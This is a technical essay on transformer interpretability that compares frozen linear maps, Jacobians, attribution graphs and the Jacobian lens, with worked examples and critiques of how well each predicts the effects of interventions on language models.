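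Golden also tried steering models with the map. Golden computed the frozen map up to an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and blended the result with the model's own activation for that prompt at the same layer. Given "Here is a painting of the", the steered Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Gemma 3 12B, given the start of a sentence about a trip to New York, described a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Llama 3.1 8B put a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon.

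Golden takes this success to validate the claim that the map captures actual semantic representations. Three pilot examples are weak evidence for this, especially without a comparison to ordinary steering. If one term σuvᵀ dominates the map, applying the map to any new input gives roughly a multiple of u, so the method would amount to adding a fixed steering vector whose strength depends on the prompt. The examples also apply the map to inputs other than the one it was computed for, where it is no longer exact.

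### Why the frozen map is not the derivative

If f(x) = A(x)x, the product rule gives two terms for a small change dx:

df = A(x) dx + (dA) x

The frozen form keeps the first term and drops the second, which describes how the gates, attention weights and divisors respond to the change. In a ReLU network the second term is zero inside a linear region, because the on/off pattern doesn't change there. The frozen form and the derivative are therefore the same matrix for the bias-free image denoisers, but they differ in a transformer.

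Swish (also known as SiLU), f(x) = x·s(x) with the logistic function s, shows how much this can matter. At x = −2, the frozen slope is s(−2) = 0.119, and 0.119 × (−2) gives the correct output of −0.238. The true derivative is

s(x) + x·s(x)(1 − s(x)) = 0.119 − 0.210 = −0.091

Now move x from −2 to −1.5:

| | Change in f |
|---|---|
| True change | −0.035 |
| Predicted by the derivative | −0.045 |
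| Predicted by the frozen form | +0.060 |

The frozen form gives the exact output at −2 but predicts the wrong sign for the effect of an intervention. The same happens at every x below about −1.28, where Swish slopes downward while its frozen slope remains positive. As the step shrinks, the relative error of the derivative's prediction at −2 goes to zero, but the relative error of the frozen form's prediction tends to 231%. The frozen form's linearity radius there is therefore zero for any tolerance below 231%.

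In RMSNorm, the frozen form wrongly predicts the effect of scaling the input. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) also doubles the divisor, so the output doesn't change. The derivative in this direction is zero, which is correct, but the frozen form predicts that the output will double.

Golden argues that the map's failure at nearby inputs matters less for language models, because prompts consist of tokens and there is no obvious need to explore points between their embeddings. That is reasonable for someone who wants an account of one output. But replacing one token with another also changes the gates, so the frozen form doesn't predict the effect of editing a prompt either. Experimenters who patch or steer a model change its activations by arbitrary amounts, and for them the behaviour away from the original point is what counts. (Some rules for estimating the effects of patches also hold certain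 factors fixed during differentiation, but as a deliberate correction to the gradient, which experimenters can check against real patches.)

### Attribution graphs

A single matrix per token contains no intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the same technique to recover them. It presents attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrived at one output on one prompt, for an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

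They first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. It consists of units called features, up to 10 million for the small model and 30 million for Haiku. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one layer. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the feature is active and adds fixed vectors, scaled by its activity, to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Training penalizes activity, so few features are active at a time, on average 88 per token in the largest transcoder for the small model. Many features respond to something people can recognize, such as the word "digital".

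When the transcoder replaced the MLP blocks, the small model's most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study, which matches the original exactly on that prompt. It adds back whatever the transcoder missed in each MLP output as a fixed error term, and it holds the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values from the original run.

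The only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds. The weighted sum that enters a feature t is then exactly

hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

where s runs over the earlier active features, the token embeddings and the error terms. Here aₛ is the activity of s, and wₛₜ is the derivative of hₜ with respect to aₛ with everything else frozen. Each product aₛwₛₜ is one arrow in the graph. Because the arrows into a feature add up to its input, there is no ambiguity within this model about how much each source contributed.

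For example, the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right first letters, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

Some of the exactness comes from the error terms, which nobody can interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters of a request for malware and gave it to Haiku, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

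The frozen attention weights leave a more systematic gap. The graph shows the information that a head moves from one position to another, but not why the head attended to that position. For example, Haiku continues the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction. In simple transformers, researchers know that a head attends to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word, but the graph doesn't show any such matching.

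The gap also affects factual questions. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, in which 1945 was option B. The graph traces the answer to a feature active on the tokens after "(b)" but doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year. Further experiments revealed three features that seem to mark correct answers and that influence the choice through attention. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

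Freezing the attention weights can hide an effect entirely. Suppose a head attends equally to two words whose values are +1 and −1, so its output is 0. If a change elsewhere raises the first word's attention score by 1, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the output rises to 0.46. With the weights frozen at 0.5 each, the predicted change is zero.

One could try to explain the scores themselves. Each score is a product of two linear functions, one of the position that attends and one of the position it attends to, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features. Explaining a score this way is difficult because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

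### How well the graphs predict interventions

The local replacement model matches the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues test the graphs by changing features in the original model and observing the effects. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is a little generous because a model with frozen attention generally doesn't have the correct slope at the original point, as a Taylor approximation would.

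In one test, Haiku was asked to add 36 and 59. The graph contains one path that computes the last digit and another that estimates the size of the sum. When the experimenters reversed the sign of the features for a last digit of 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The path for size was mostly intact, which fits an answer in the 90s, and 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

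These interventions kept the attention weights at their original values, so they test the part of the graph that deals with frozen attention and cannot reveal effects that a change would have had by redirecting attention. They are also coarse, because the experimenters usually changed several features at once, chose the layer range with the largest effect, and mainly checked whether other features went up or down as expected.

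Broader measurements gave mixed results. For pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence computed from the graph with the effect of switching off the earlier feature on the later one. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are fairly good at picking out the stronger connections. But this coefficient only compares rankings, so it doesn't measure how accurately the graphs predict the size of an effect.

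They also applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and to the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared size of the true change, most of it comes from the difference in direction, because rescaling a prediction with a cosine of 0.8 can reduce the error only to 0.36.

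The discrepancies grow considerably over further layers. The predicted direction of change gradually becomes less accurate, but the predicted size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalization divisors are the cause. This would fit the RMSNorm example, where the divisor in the original model increases with the activation and counteracts its growth, which nothing does in the frozen model.

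### Many exact forms for the same output

Another objection to treating a frozen form as an explanation is that many different matrices reproduce the output exactly at the same input. Any smooth function with f(0) = 0 can be written as A(x)x, where one choice for A(x) is the average of the Jacobian along the line from zero to x. Adding any matrix that maps x to zero gives another valid choice. For a single token in Llama 3.2 3B, the matrix has about 9.4 million entries, but reproducing the output imposes only 3,072 equations on them.

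SwiGLU can be written as a linear form in more than one way. Suppose the gate depends on x₁ and the gated value is x₂, so the output is Swish(x₁)·x₂. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, this is 1.762 × 3 = 5.285. Golden's formula freezes the whole gate, which gives 1.762·x₂ and attributes the entire output to x₂. But Swish(x₁) is x₁·s(x₁), so freezing s(x₁)·x₂ at 2.642 instead gives 2.642·x₁, which attributes the entire output to x₁. Both forms, and any weighted average of them, are exact at this input and use only quantities from the model's own computation. If x₁ came from one word of the prompt and x₂ from another, the two forms would attribute the output to different words. The true derivatives, 3.27 for x₁ and 1.76 for x₂, show that a small change to either would change the output.

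The best reply is that some choices of what to fix match the architecture better than others. Attention weights determine where information comes from, and value vectors carry it, so it is natural to fix the attention weights and trace the value vectors. This choice also corresponds to a possible experiment. If an experimenter changes the embeddings but holds every gate, attention weight and divisor at its original value, the frozen form predicts the output exactly, however large the change.

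The frozen form shows how much each token contributed, given where attention went and which gates were open. This is useful when the routing is uninteresting, as in the acronym example. The contributions are also accurate for "Aunt Sally", but they don't explain the routing, which is the interesting part of that example.

Golden proposes computing the map for many predictions and looking for patterns across them. Recurring directions would be evidence about the model that an exact map for one prompt cannot provide. However, they could still depend on which factors were frozen, and they would not show whether the true derivatives agree across inputs.

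## Whether layers act as the same linear map on different inputs

A frozen form reproduces the output on one prompt, and a Jacobian predicts the effects of small changes around one activation. Using either on a new prompt requires computing it again. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 entries, so the Jacobian of each of the 32 layers has about 17 million. If one matrix per layer worked for every prompt, it would save a great deal of computation.

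This shortcut rests on the claim that, for activations a and a′ that the model reaches at the same layer on different inputs,

J(a) ≈ J(a′)

Skifstad and colleagues rely on layers acting as the same linear map on different inputs. They compute each layer's Jacobian once, at the average activation over a set of prompts, and reuse it in a controller that steers the model on new prompts.

The Jacobians should differ between inputs because the gates, attention weights and normalization divisors all depend on the input. Normalization, for example, gives an attention or MLP block the same contribution at 2x as at x. Adding a vector d to 2x then has the same effect as adding d/2 to x, so the contribution's Jacobian is half as large at 2x. The claim can therefore hold only approximately, and the important question is how large the differences are.

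### Jacobians with similar output directions

Skifstad and colleagues compare two Jacobians W and X by keeping the m strongest terms σuvᵀ of each one's singular value decomposition and computing

sim(W, X) = ‖(U_W Σ_W)ᵀ U_X Σ_X‖∗ / (‖Σ_W‖ ‖Σ_X‖)

where the columns of U are the output directions u, and Σ is the diagonal matrix of strengths. The norm in the numerator is the sum of the singular values, and each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared strengths. The score runs from 0 to 1. If m = 1, it is the cosine of the angle between the two leading output directions, ignoring the sign.

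They keep m far below the full dimension because two large subspaces of the same space overlap whatever the matrices are. They also found that a few strong terms dominate each Jacobian, and that the strengths of the terms follow a very similar profile from one input to the next. Similar strengths don't imply similar directions, so they needed the score as well.

One experiment compared all pairs of 50 Jacobians sampled at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, giving 1,225 similarity scores per layer. For prompts on arbitrary subjects, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and were lower in the middle. For prompts related to a single concept, "cloud", they were more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. All of these scores were clearly above the baseline scores for random matrices with orthonormal columns.

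The pattern was similar in Qwen-2.5-3B and two Llama models. Skifstad and colleagues also tried less uniform sets of prompts, including code, Japanese text and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Jacobians from the same set were more alike than those from different sets, though the similarity between sets was still well above zero. A matrix computed on one kind of text is therefore likely to be a worse substitute on another.

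The random baseline rules out chance, but some of the similarity could still come from the transformer architecture. A fairer comparison would include the same network with untrained weights.

### What the score leaves out

The formula contains the output directions u but not the input directions v. Suppose one Jacobian maps (x, y) to (x, 0) and another maps (x, y) to (y, 0). They have the same leading output direction and the same strength, so their score is 1. But a push along the first coordinate passes through the first map unchanged and has no effect in the second. A Jacobian and its negative also score 1, although they predict opposite effects for every push.

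How much this matters depends on the layer. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) measures how much a layer's 64 leading input directions overlap with its 64 leading output directions. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for random directions. In Llama 3.1 8B it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, with similar patterns in OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. If Gemma-2-2B resembles these models, agreement in output directions implies fair agreement in input directions in late layers, but very little in early ones. The score of 0.8 in early layers would then be compatible with large differences in how the layer responds to a given push.

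Even a high score can go with large errors. Suppose a single term dominates each of two Jacobians, and that they share the same strength and input direction. The score is then the cosine of the angle between their output directions:

| Score | Angle | Error from using one Jacobian in place of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18° | 32% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 63% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 100% |

The error is relative to the size of the true change, so predicting no change gives an error of 100%. Real Jacobians have more than one term, so these figures can't be used to convert Gemma's scores into prediction errors, but they show that a score of 0.5 is a weak basis for treating two maps as interchangeable.

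A more direct test would take a layer's Jacobian from one prompt, use it to predict the effect of perturbing the layer's input on another prompt, and compare the prediction with the actual effect. It would also need a simple baseline, such as assuming that the perturbation passes through the layer unchanged.

### How the residual connection raises linearity scores

That simple baseline is hard to beat when a layer adds little to the residual stream. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024), Razzhigaev and colleagues found a nearly perfect linear relationship between the activations entering a layer and those leaving it, with a similarity score of 0.99. The score fell when they removed the residual part and measured only the layer's own contribution. They attribute the difference to the small size of these contributions.

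If a layer adds a vector a tenth as long as the residual stream, predicting that the output equals the input scores about 0.99 on a measure based on the share of squared length explained. This is true even if the added vector is random noise.

A linear fit across many activations doesn't measure the Jacobian at each one, so a high score for the fit wouldn't show that the Jacobians agree, even without the residual connection. For example, if numbers between 0 and 100 are rounded to the nearest whole number, a straight line with slope 1 accounts for about 99.99% of the variance in the results. But the true slope is zero almost everywhere, so the line is useless for predicting the effect of a small change in the input.

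The same confound affects Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is J = I + R, where the identity matrix I comes from the residual connection and R is the Jacobian of the layer's own contribution. Fernando and Guitchounts computed both J and R for Llama 3.1 8B. The size of R relative to J falls from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth. R's input and output directions overlap by less than about 0.20 at every layer, so the near-symmetry of late layers' Jacobians comes mostly from I rather than R.

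These ratios give a rough estimate of how much the identity could inflate the similarity between Jacobians. Suppose two Jacobians of the same layer have contributions R that are orthogonal to each other and to the identity, with each matrix treated as a long vector. Their cosine similarity is then 1 − r², where r is the size of R relative to J. This is 0.07 at r = 0.963, but 0.73 at r = 0.518. Comparing whole matrices would therefore make the late layer look consistent across inputs even if its contribution had changed completely.

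The subspace score of Skifstad and colleagues behaves differently. Their Jacobians include the identity, but the identity scales all directions equally, so it does not determine which subspace leads. When R is small, the leading directions depend on small details of R, and two nearly identical Jacobians can get a low score. This may partly explain the lower scores in the middle layers. Fernando and Guitchounts found a much smaller gap between the largest and smallest singular values in the middle of Llama than at either end, which would make the leading directions less clearly defined. The score can therefore understate as well as overstate how similar two maps are.

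Some methods for reading activations average Jacobians over inputs, which makes the confound worse. The identity is the same in every Jacobian, so averaging leaves it unchanged, while the parts of R that differ between inputs partly cancel. The average can therefore look closer to the identity than any of the individual Jacobians. Fernando and Guitchounts computed their overlap measure on averages of 1,000 Jacobians per layer.

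They also repeated their measurements at three stages of OLMo's training. With random weights, the middle and late layers were almost symmetric, with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.98, and their eigenvalues clustered around 1, so their matrices were close to the identity. By the end of pretraining, the overlap had fallen from 0.64 to 0.43 in the early layers, to 0.65 in the middle layers, and to 0.86 in the late ones. An untrained transformer would therefore pass many tests of linearity, and of sharing one map across inputs, because its layers barely change their inputs. Training moves the layers away from this state, so evidence from an early checkpoint may not carry over to the finished model.

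### The rest of the text

A Jacobian with one row and one column per entry of an activation describes how a change at one token position affects the same position. In a transformer layer, this Jacobian can differ between two texts even if the last token's activation is identical in both, because attention also uses the activations of the other tokens.

Fernando and Guitchounts leave this out. They take the activation of the last token in a WikiText passage and feed it through a copy of the layer as if it were the only token. Its attention weight on itself is therefore always 1. In the actual passage, that weight might be 0.1, with the rest spread over earlier words, and changing the activation could change all of these weights. Their derivatives are exact for the single-token computation, but the model didn't perform that computation on the passage. The method probably also makes Jacobians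 from different passages look more alike than they are, because it removes one of the main sources of difference between them.

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, keep the context by holding the activations of all earlier tokens at their values for the prompt and varying only those of the last token. In a model that generates text from left to right, this is exact for a change made at the last token, since that change can't affect earlier positions. However, the resulting Jacobian is specific to that prompt.

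A full description of a layer also needs the effects of each token on later ones. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, derive their form for an attention layer with fixed attention weights. The effect of position s on a later position t is

Σₕ aₛₜʰ Wʰ

where h runs over the attention heads, aₛₜʰ is the attention that head h pays from t to s, and Wʰ is a matrix of fixed weights. The matrices Wʰ are the same for every input, but their coefficients change with the text.

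Measurements on a whole model are consistent with this. For each of 85 documents, Maiorca and colleagues used the Jacobian from the input embeddings to the logits to estimate how strongly each input token influences the outputs of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They compared this with the attention each token receives, after removing the effect of its position. The average rank correlation was 0.635 when both measures came from the same document and 0.022 when they came from different documents, so which tokens matter is specific to the text.

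Each head's share of the model's total attention, weighted by how much the head writes, does stay stable across documents. On a single document, these shares had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their average over other documents. A shared description of a layer could thus record what each head writes and roughly how much, but not which tokens the head reads.

### One layer on different tokens

Patrawala and colleagues measured how accurate a Jacobian is near the activation where they computed it. They chose 46 cases in which a layer opposes the previous layer's contribution. In each case, they added α times that contribution to the layer's input and compared the true change in the layer's own contribution with the change the Jacobian predicts. For α between −0.1 and 0.1, the error was about 5% of the true change.

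This is good evidence of local accuracy because the measure excludes the residual connection, which could otherwise hide a poor prediction. However, the test covers only one direction per case, and the perturbation is small, at a tenth of one layer's contribution. Each Jacobian was also tested at the activation where it was computed, so the result doesn't show whether a Jacobian from one token works on another.

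Other results in the same paper show that the number of layers in Llama 3.1 8B that clearly oppose their predecessor depends on the token. It averages 16.7 on the token "202", 7.6 on "sustainability" and zero on the marker that begins a text. Some layers must therefore oppose their predecessor on one token but not on another. Patrawala and colleagues also examined how layers respond along the strongest directions of the previous contribution. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 (cancellation) and 0.5 (amplification) in 50 cases with opposition, and around 0 in 50 cases without it.

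One explanation is that the layer's Jacobian changes with the token. But a layer with a fixed Jacobian could behave the same way if it always cancels certain directions and the previous layer writes along them only on some tokens. Comparing the layer's Jacobians along those directions on both kinds of token would distinguish the two explanations.

Researchers have also compared Jacobians of different layers. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2025), cited by Nettasinghe and Joseph, found that singular directions align across the layers of many language models. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the leading output directions of each layer overlap with the leading input directions of the next only at or near chance level. These results need not conflict, since layers can write to similar directions without reading from the directions the previous layer writes to. Neither result shows whether a layer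 acts similarly on different inputs, because neighbouring layers could align on every prompt while all changing together from prompt to prompt.

### How errors build up over layers

A method that predicts the effect of a push on the model's output has to chain many layers together. Let δₖ be the true change in the stream as it enters layer k, and let eₖ be the error of the prediction at that point. Suppose the prediction uses a shared matrix Sₖ in place of the layer's true Jacobian Jₖ. After one more layer, the error is

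eₖ₊₁ = Sₖeₖ + (Jₖ − Sₖ)δₖ + rₖ

The first term is the error carried over from earlier layers, transformed by the new layer. The second comes from using a matrix computed for other inputs, and the third, rₖ, comes from the layer's curvature. Using the true Jacobians eliminates only the second term.

If every layer makes the change 5% larger than predicted, and all these errors point the same way, then after 30 layers the true change is

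1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3

times the predicted one. This illustrates a bad case and is not a measurement of any model. If the errors instead point in unrelated directions and the layers neither amplify nor shrink them, they add up to only about 0.05 × √30, or 27%.

The 5% error that Patrawala and colleagues found is in the layer's contribution, not the whole stream, so it can't be used directly in this formula. If the contribution's response is 30% as large as the push and in the same direction, a 5% error in it changes the result by little more than 1%. But if the contribution cancels 90% of the push, a 5% error in it is 45% of what is left. Linear predictions are therefore least reliable along directions that the next layer removes.

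Later layers can also amplify or suppress an error. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers in Llama 3.1 8B and estimated how many directions carry most of the effect. For the last layer alone the number was about 436 out of 4,096, and for the product of all 32 layers it was 6.7. Most errors introduced early thus fade relative to the few that lie along these surviving directions. (This estimate, too, treats each token as if it stood alone.)

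A layer can amplify an error by a factor much larger than any of its eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has only the eigenvalue 0.5, yet it maps (0, 1) to (10, 0.5). This can happen when a matrix's eigenvectors aren't at right angles. Fernando and Guitchounts found that this property of trained layers makes the product of their Jacobians several orders of magnitude larger than it would be with the same eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors.

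In practice, chaining can work well for small pushes if the Jacobians come from the right prompt. Nettasinghe and Joseph reduced the Jacobians of GPT-2 models to 32 dimensions and multiplied them to predict how much a small push at each layer would change a final score for a concept such as toxicity. They then made the pushes in the full model. Across their tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured effects depended strongly on model size:

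| Model | Mean rank correlation | Mean linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

For tiny pushes, the chain rule guarantees that the full Jacobians give the right answer. The result also shows that, in the largest of these models, 32 dimensions are enough and the pushes were small enough. A correlation would not reveal an error that multiplied all the predictions by the same factor, but it would reveal one that grew with every layer, because that error would distort the predictions for early pushes more than those for late ones. The linear correlation of 0.997 is therefore evidence against strong compounding in GPT-2-large, at least for small pushes. With larger pushes, the curvature terms matter again, and a stack of gently curved layers can produce sharp boundaries that no single layer has.

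There is less evidence that the errors stay small when the matrices come from other prompts. Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on their controller's accumulated error. The bound adds up the error from each layer's curvature, multiplied by the most that later layers can amplify it. It also includes a term for each layer because they linearize around average activations, and applying a layer to its average input does not generally give its average output.

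They estimated the curvature constants for Gemma-2-2B from sampled runs, and the bound held in all ten runs used to check it. On unusual inputs, such as a Japanese prompt steered with matrices computed for code, the linearization error grew and the bound became looser, but the activations still followed their targets about as well as before. However, the controller keeps errors from accumulating by measuring and correcting the activation at every layer, while a prediction made once at the start with the same shared matrices gets no such corrections.

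## Reading a model through averaged Jacobians

Two methods average Jacobians over many prompts and use the result to describe in words what an activation means, even though a matrix computed on some prompts loses accuracy on others. The older method handles one kind of fact at a time, while the newer one covers every token a model might produce.

### One matrix for each relation

A language model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Miles Davis is the subject, playing an instrument is the relation, and the trumpet is the object. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single affine map per relation can produce the right object from any subject.

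Let s be the activation at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and let F(s) be the final activation from which the model predicts the object. Around one subject s₀, the first-order approximation is

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b

where W is the Jacobian at s₀ and b = F(s₀) − Ws₀. Hernandez and colleagues computed W and b for eight subjects, averaged them, and applied the result to new subjects. Going from one musician to another is a large step, so the derivative alone gives no guarantee that this will work.

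The averaged maps underestimated how much the output changes from subject to subject, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied W by a constant set once per model. For the open model GPT-J, it was 2.25 in their main causal test. They link the underestimate to normalization. Whatever the cause, a first-order approximation that was accurate over the distance between two subjects wouldn't need this factor.

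The evaluation covered 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, and kept only the facts that the model itself got right. For 48% of the relations, the map's top token matched the model's for a majority of subjects. Fitting a linear regression to eight examples and adding a fixed vector to s both did worse. This makes sense, because an example gives the output at one point, while a Jacobian also describes how the output responds to small changes to the input in any direction.

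The method fails badly on some relations. GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies in the dataset, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The relations with the worst results tend to have names of people or companies as objects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for a single layer to encode them linearly.

A map could predict the answers without describing anything the model uses. To test this, they inverted the map. Suppose the model's final activation is o for Miles Davis and o′ for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar. The edit

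Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

should turn one subject into the other, where W⁺ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest terms of W. The edit succeeds if the model now says that Miles Davis plays the guitar. On selected relations, such edits worked about as well as replacing s with the activation for Cat Stevens.

For almost all relations, the edits had a higher success rate than the map's predictions of the model's answers. The edit is an easier test, since o and o′ both come from the model and the constant b cancels out. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of terms separately for each relation. The two success rates had a correlation of 0.84 across relations when they made these choices to get the best edits, and a weaker one when they made them to get the best predictions.

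The maps can also reveal information missing from the model's output. If a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J usually completes a third statement with Oslo too. On 11,891 prompts of this kind, its top answer was correct 2% of the time. Applying the relation's map to the last mention of the subject gave the correct answer 54% of the time.

### Word forms, and what the constant contributes

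Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, examined how much of this success depends on b. For 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, Ws alone matched GPT-J's answer 90% of the time. Adding b raised this to 95%. For other relations, such as those between a country and its capital, the figures were 40% and 61%. (When they included b, they also multiplied W by 7.)

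In some cases the map's accuracy comes mostly from b. In a test of Llama-7b on the colours of things in several languages, Ws alone scored 19% and the full map scored 70%. Predicting with s + b, without W, still scored 45%. Since b is the same for every subject, part of that score may come from favouring common colours.

Xia and Kalita say they didn't test whether their maps have a causal role. They expect one because of a correlation Hernandez and colleagues found. But that correlation was strong only with settings chosen for causal effect, and Xia and Kalita chose layers by how well the maps predicted. Their result shows that a linear map predicts word forms well, but not that GPT-J relies on it.

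### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, drop the restriction to one relation. Their Jacobian lens uses a single matrix per layer for all text:

J̄ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_layer,t]

Here h_layer,t is the residual stream at the chosen layer and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at position t′. The average E runs over all positions t, all t′ from t onward, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the paper, h_final,t′ is instead the residual stream at the penultimate layer, because including the last layer sometimes makes the readings noisier.

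To read an activation h, they compute

softmax(W_U norm(J̄h))

where norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is the matrix that produces logits. The matrix J̄ thus replaces all the later layers, and the result is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary.

Averaging is meant to separate a model's general disposition to say a word from effects specific to one text. For example, suppose a direction in activation space represents France. Pushing along it might favour "Paris" in a sentence about capitals and "French" in one about languages. Over many unrelated texts, these specific effects should shrink relative to a general tendency to mention France. But averaging can also hide real effects. If a push raises a word's logit in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero.

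Each token has a lens vector v, which is its row of W_U J̄. Ignoring the final normalization, a small push d changes the token's logit by v·d on average, to first order. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which applies the lens to language and vision models, derives from this that among small pushes of the same length, a push along v raises the logit most on average.

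An older method, the logit lens, applies the final normalization and W_U directly to h, which is the same as setting J̄ to the identity matrix. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, but the logit lens becomes unreliable sooner as you move back towards the input.

### A derivative applied to a whole activation

The lens multiplies a Jacobian by the entire activation h rather than by a small change in h. Golden's control similarly multiplied the ordinary Jacobian by the entire input. In both cases, the product gives the contribution of the whole vector only if the first-order approximation at that vector still holds at the zero vector. Differentiability doesn't guarantee this, so we need separate evidence that the lens works.

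Suppose only one MLP block remains, so the final activation is h + g(h). The block normalizes its input, so multiplying h by a positive number doesn't change g(h). The exact Jacobian at h, multiplied by h, therefore gives h and omits everything the block adds. If J̄h gives a better reading than h at this point, the improvement must come from Jacobians computed at other activations.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a statistical justification for using the average. The affine map that best predicts an output y from h, in the least-squares sense, has the slope

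Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

A 1981 result by Charles Stein implies that the average Jacobian equals this slope if h is Gaussian and y is a smooth function of h. The lens would then summarize the model's behaviour over the whole range of activations, not only near a particular h.

If f(h) = h³ and h has a standard normal distribution, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. This line leaves 40% of the variance in the output unexplained. If h is always close to 1 or −1, the average derivative is still about 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1.

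Real activations aren't Gaussian, and a model's output depends on the rest of the text. The best affine prediction also includes a constant, like b in relation decoding, but the lens omits this constant. Yan and colleagues estimated the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian activations in the open model Qwen3-8B. Both errors became smaller towards the last layers, which could explain why the lens works poorly in early layers.

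The Jacobian lens also seems to be far from the best linear predictor of the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which trains an affine map at each layer to match that output. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Jacobian lens also averages over effects on later tokens. Still, the result means that J̄ can't be justified as an accurate replacement for the later layers.

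### Reading and swapping unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues don't consider this a defect, because they want to see intermediate steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They tested six kinds of prompts with a known intermediate concept, and the Jacobian lens recovered the concept better than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two kinds, including two-step factual questions like the spider example, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of the intermediate concept.

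They then tested whether the model uses the directions that the lens identifies. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", and let c be the activation's two coordinates along them. The experimenters swap the coordinates to get c′ and replace the activation with

h + V(c′ − c)

The intervention leaves everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged. Applying it at every token position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

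On 50 two-step questions, swapping in a random alternative from the same category produced the answer matching that alternative in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using vectors from the other two lenses succeeded substantially less often.

The model seems to use the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. Swapping the concept ("spider" for "ant") took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"). If the vector for "ant" worked only because it contained a trace of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

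A broader test gave weaker results. The experimenters swapped the lens vector for one country, month, animal or number with that of another, using prompts that asked about various properties, such as a country's capital or language. The model gave the answer that matched the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred when the original concept's lens vector was only weakly present before the swap.

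Swaps change activations by a finite amount, so their success is evidence we can't get from a derivative. It is better evidence about the directions of the changes than about their sizes, because a swap counts as successful if the right answer ranks first. Doubling the strength of the swaps improved the results, which suggests that the original size was often too small.

Lens vectors account for a small part of an activation. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They split this direction into a part made up of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the experimenters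 held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values.

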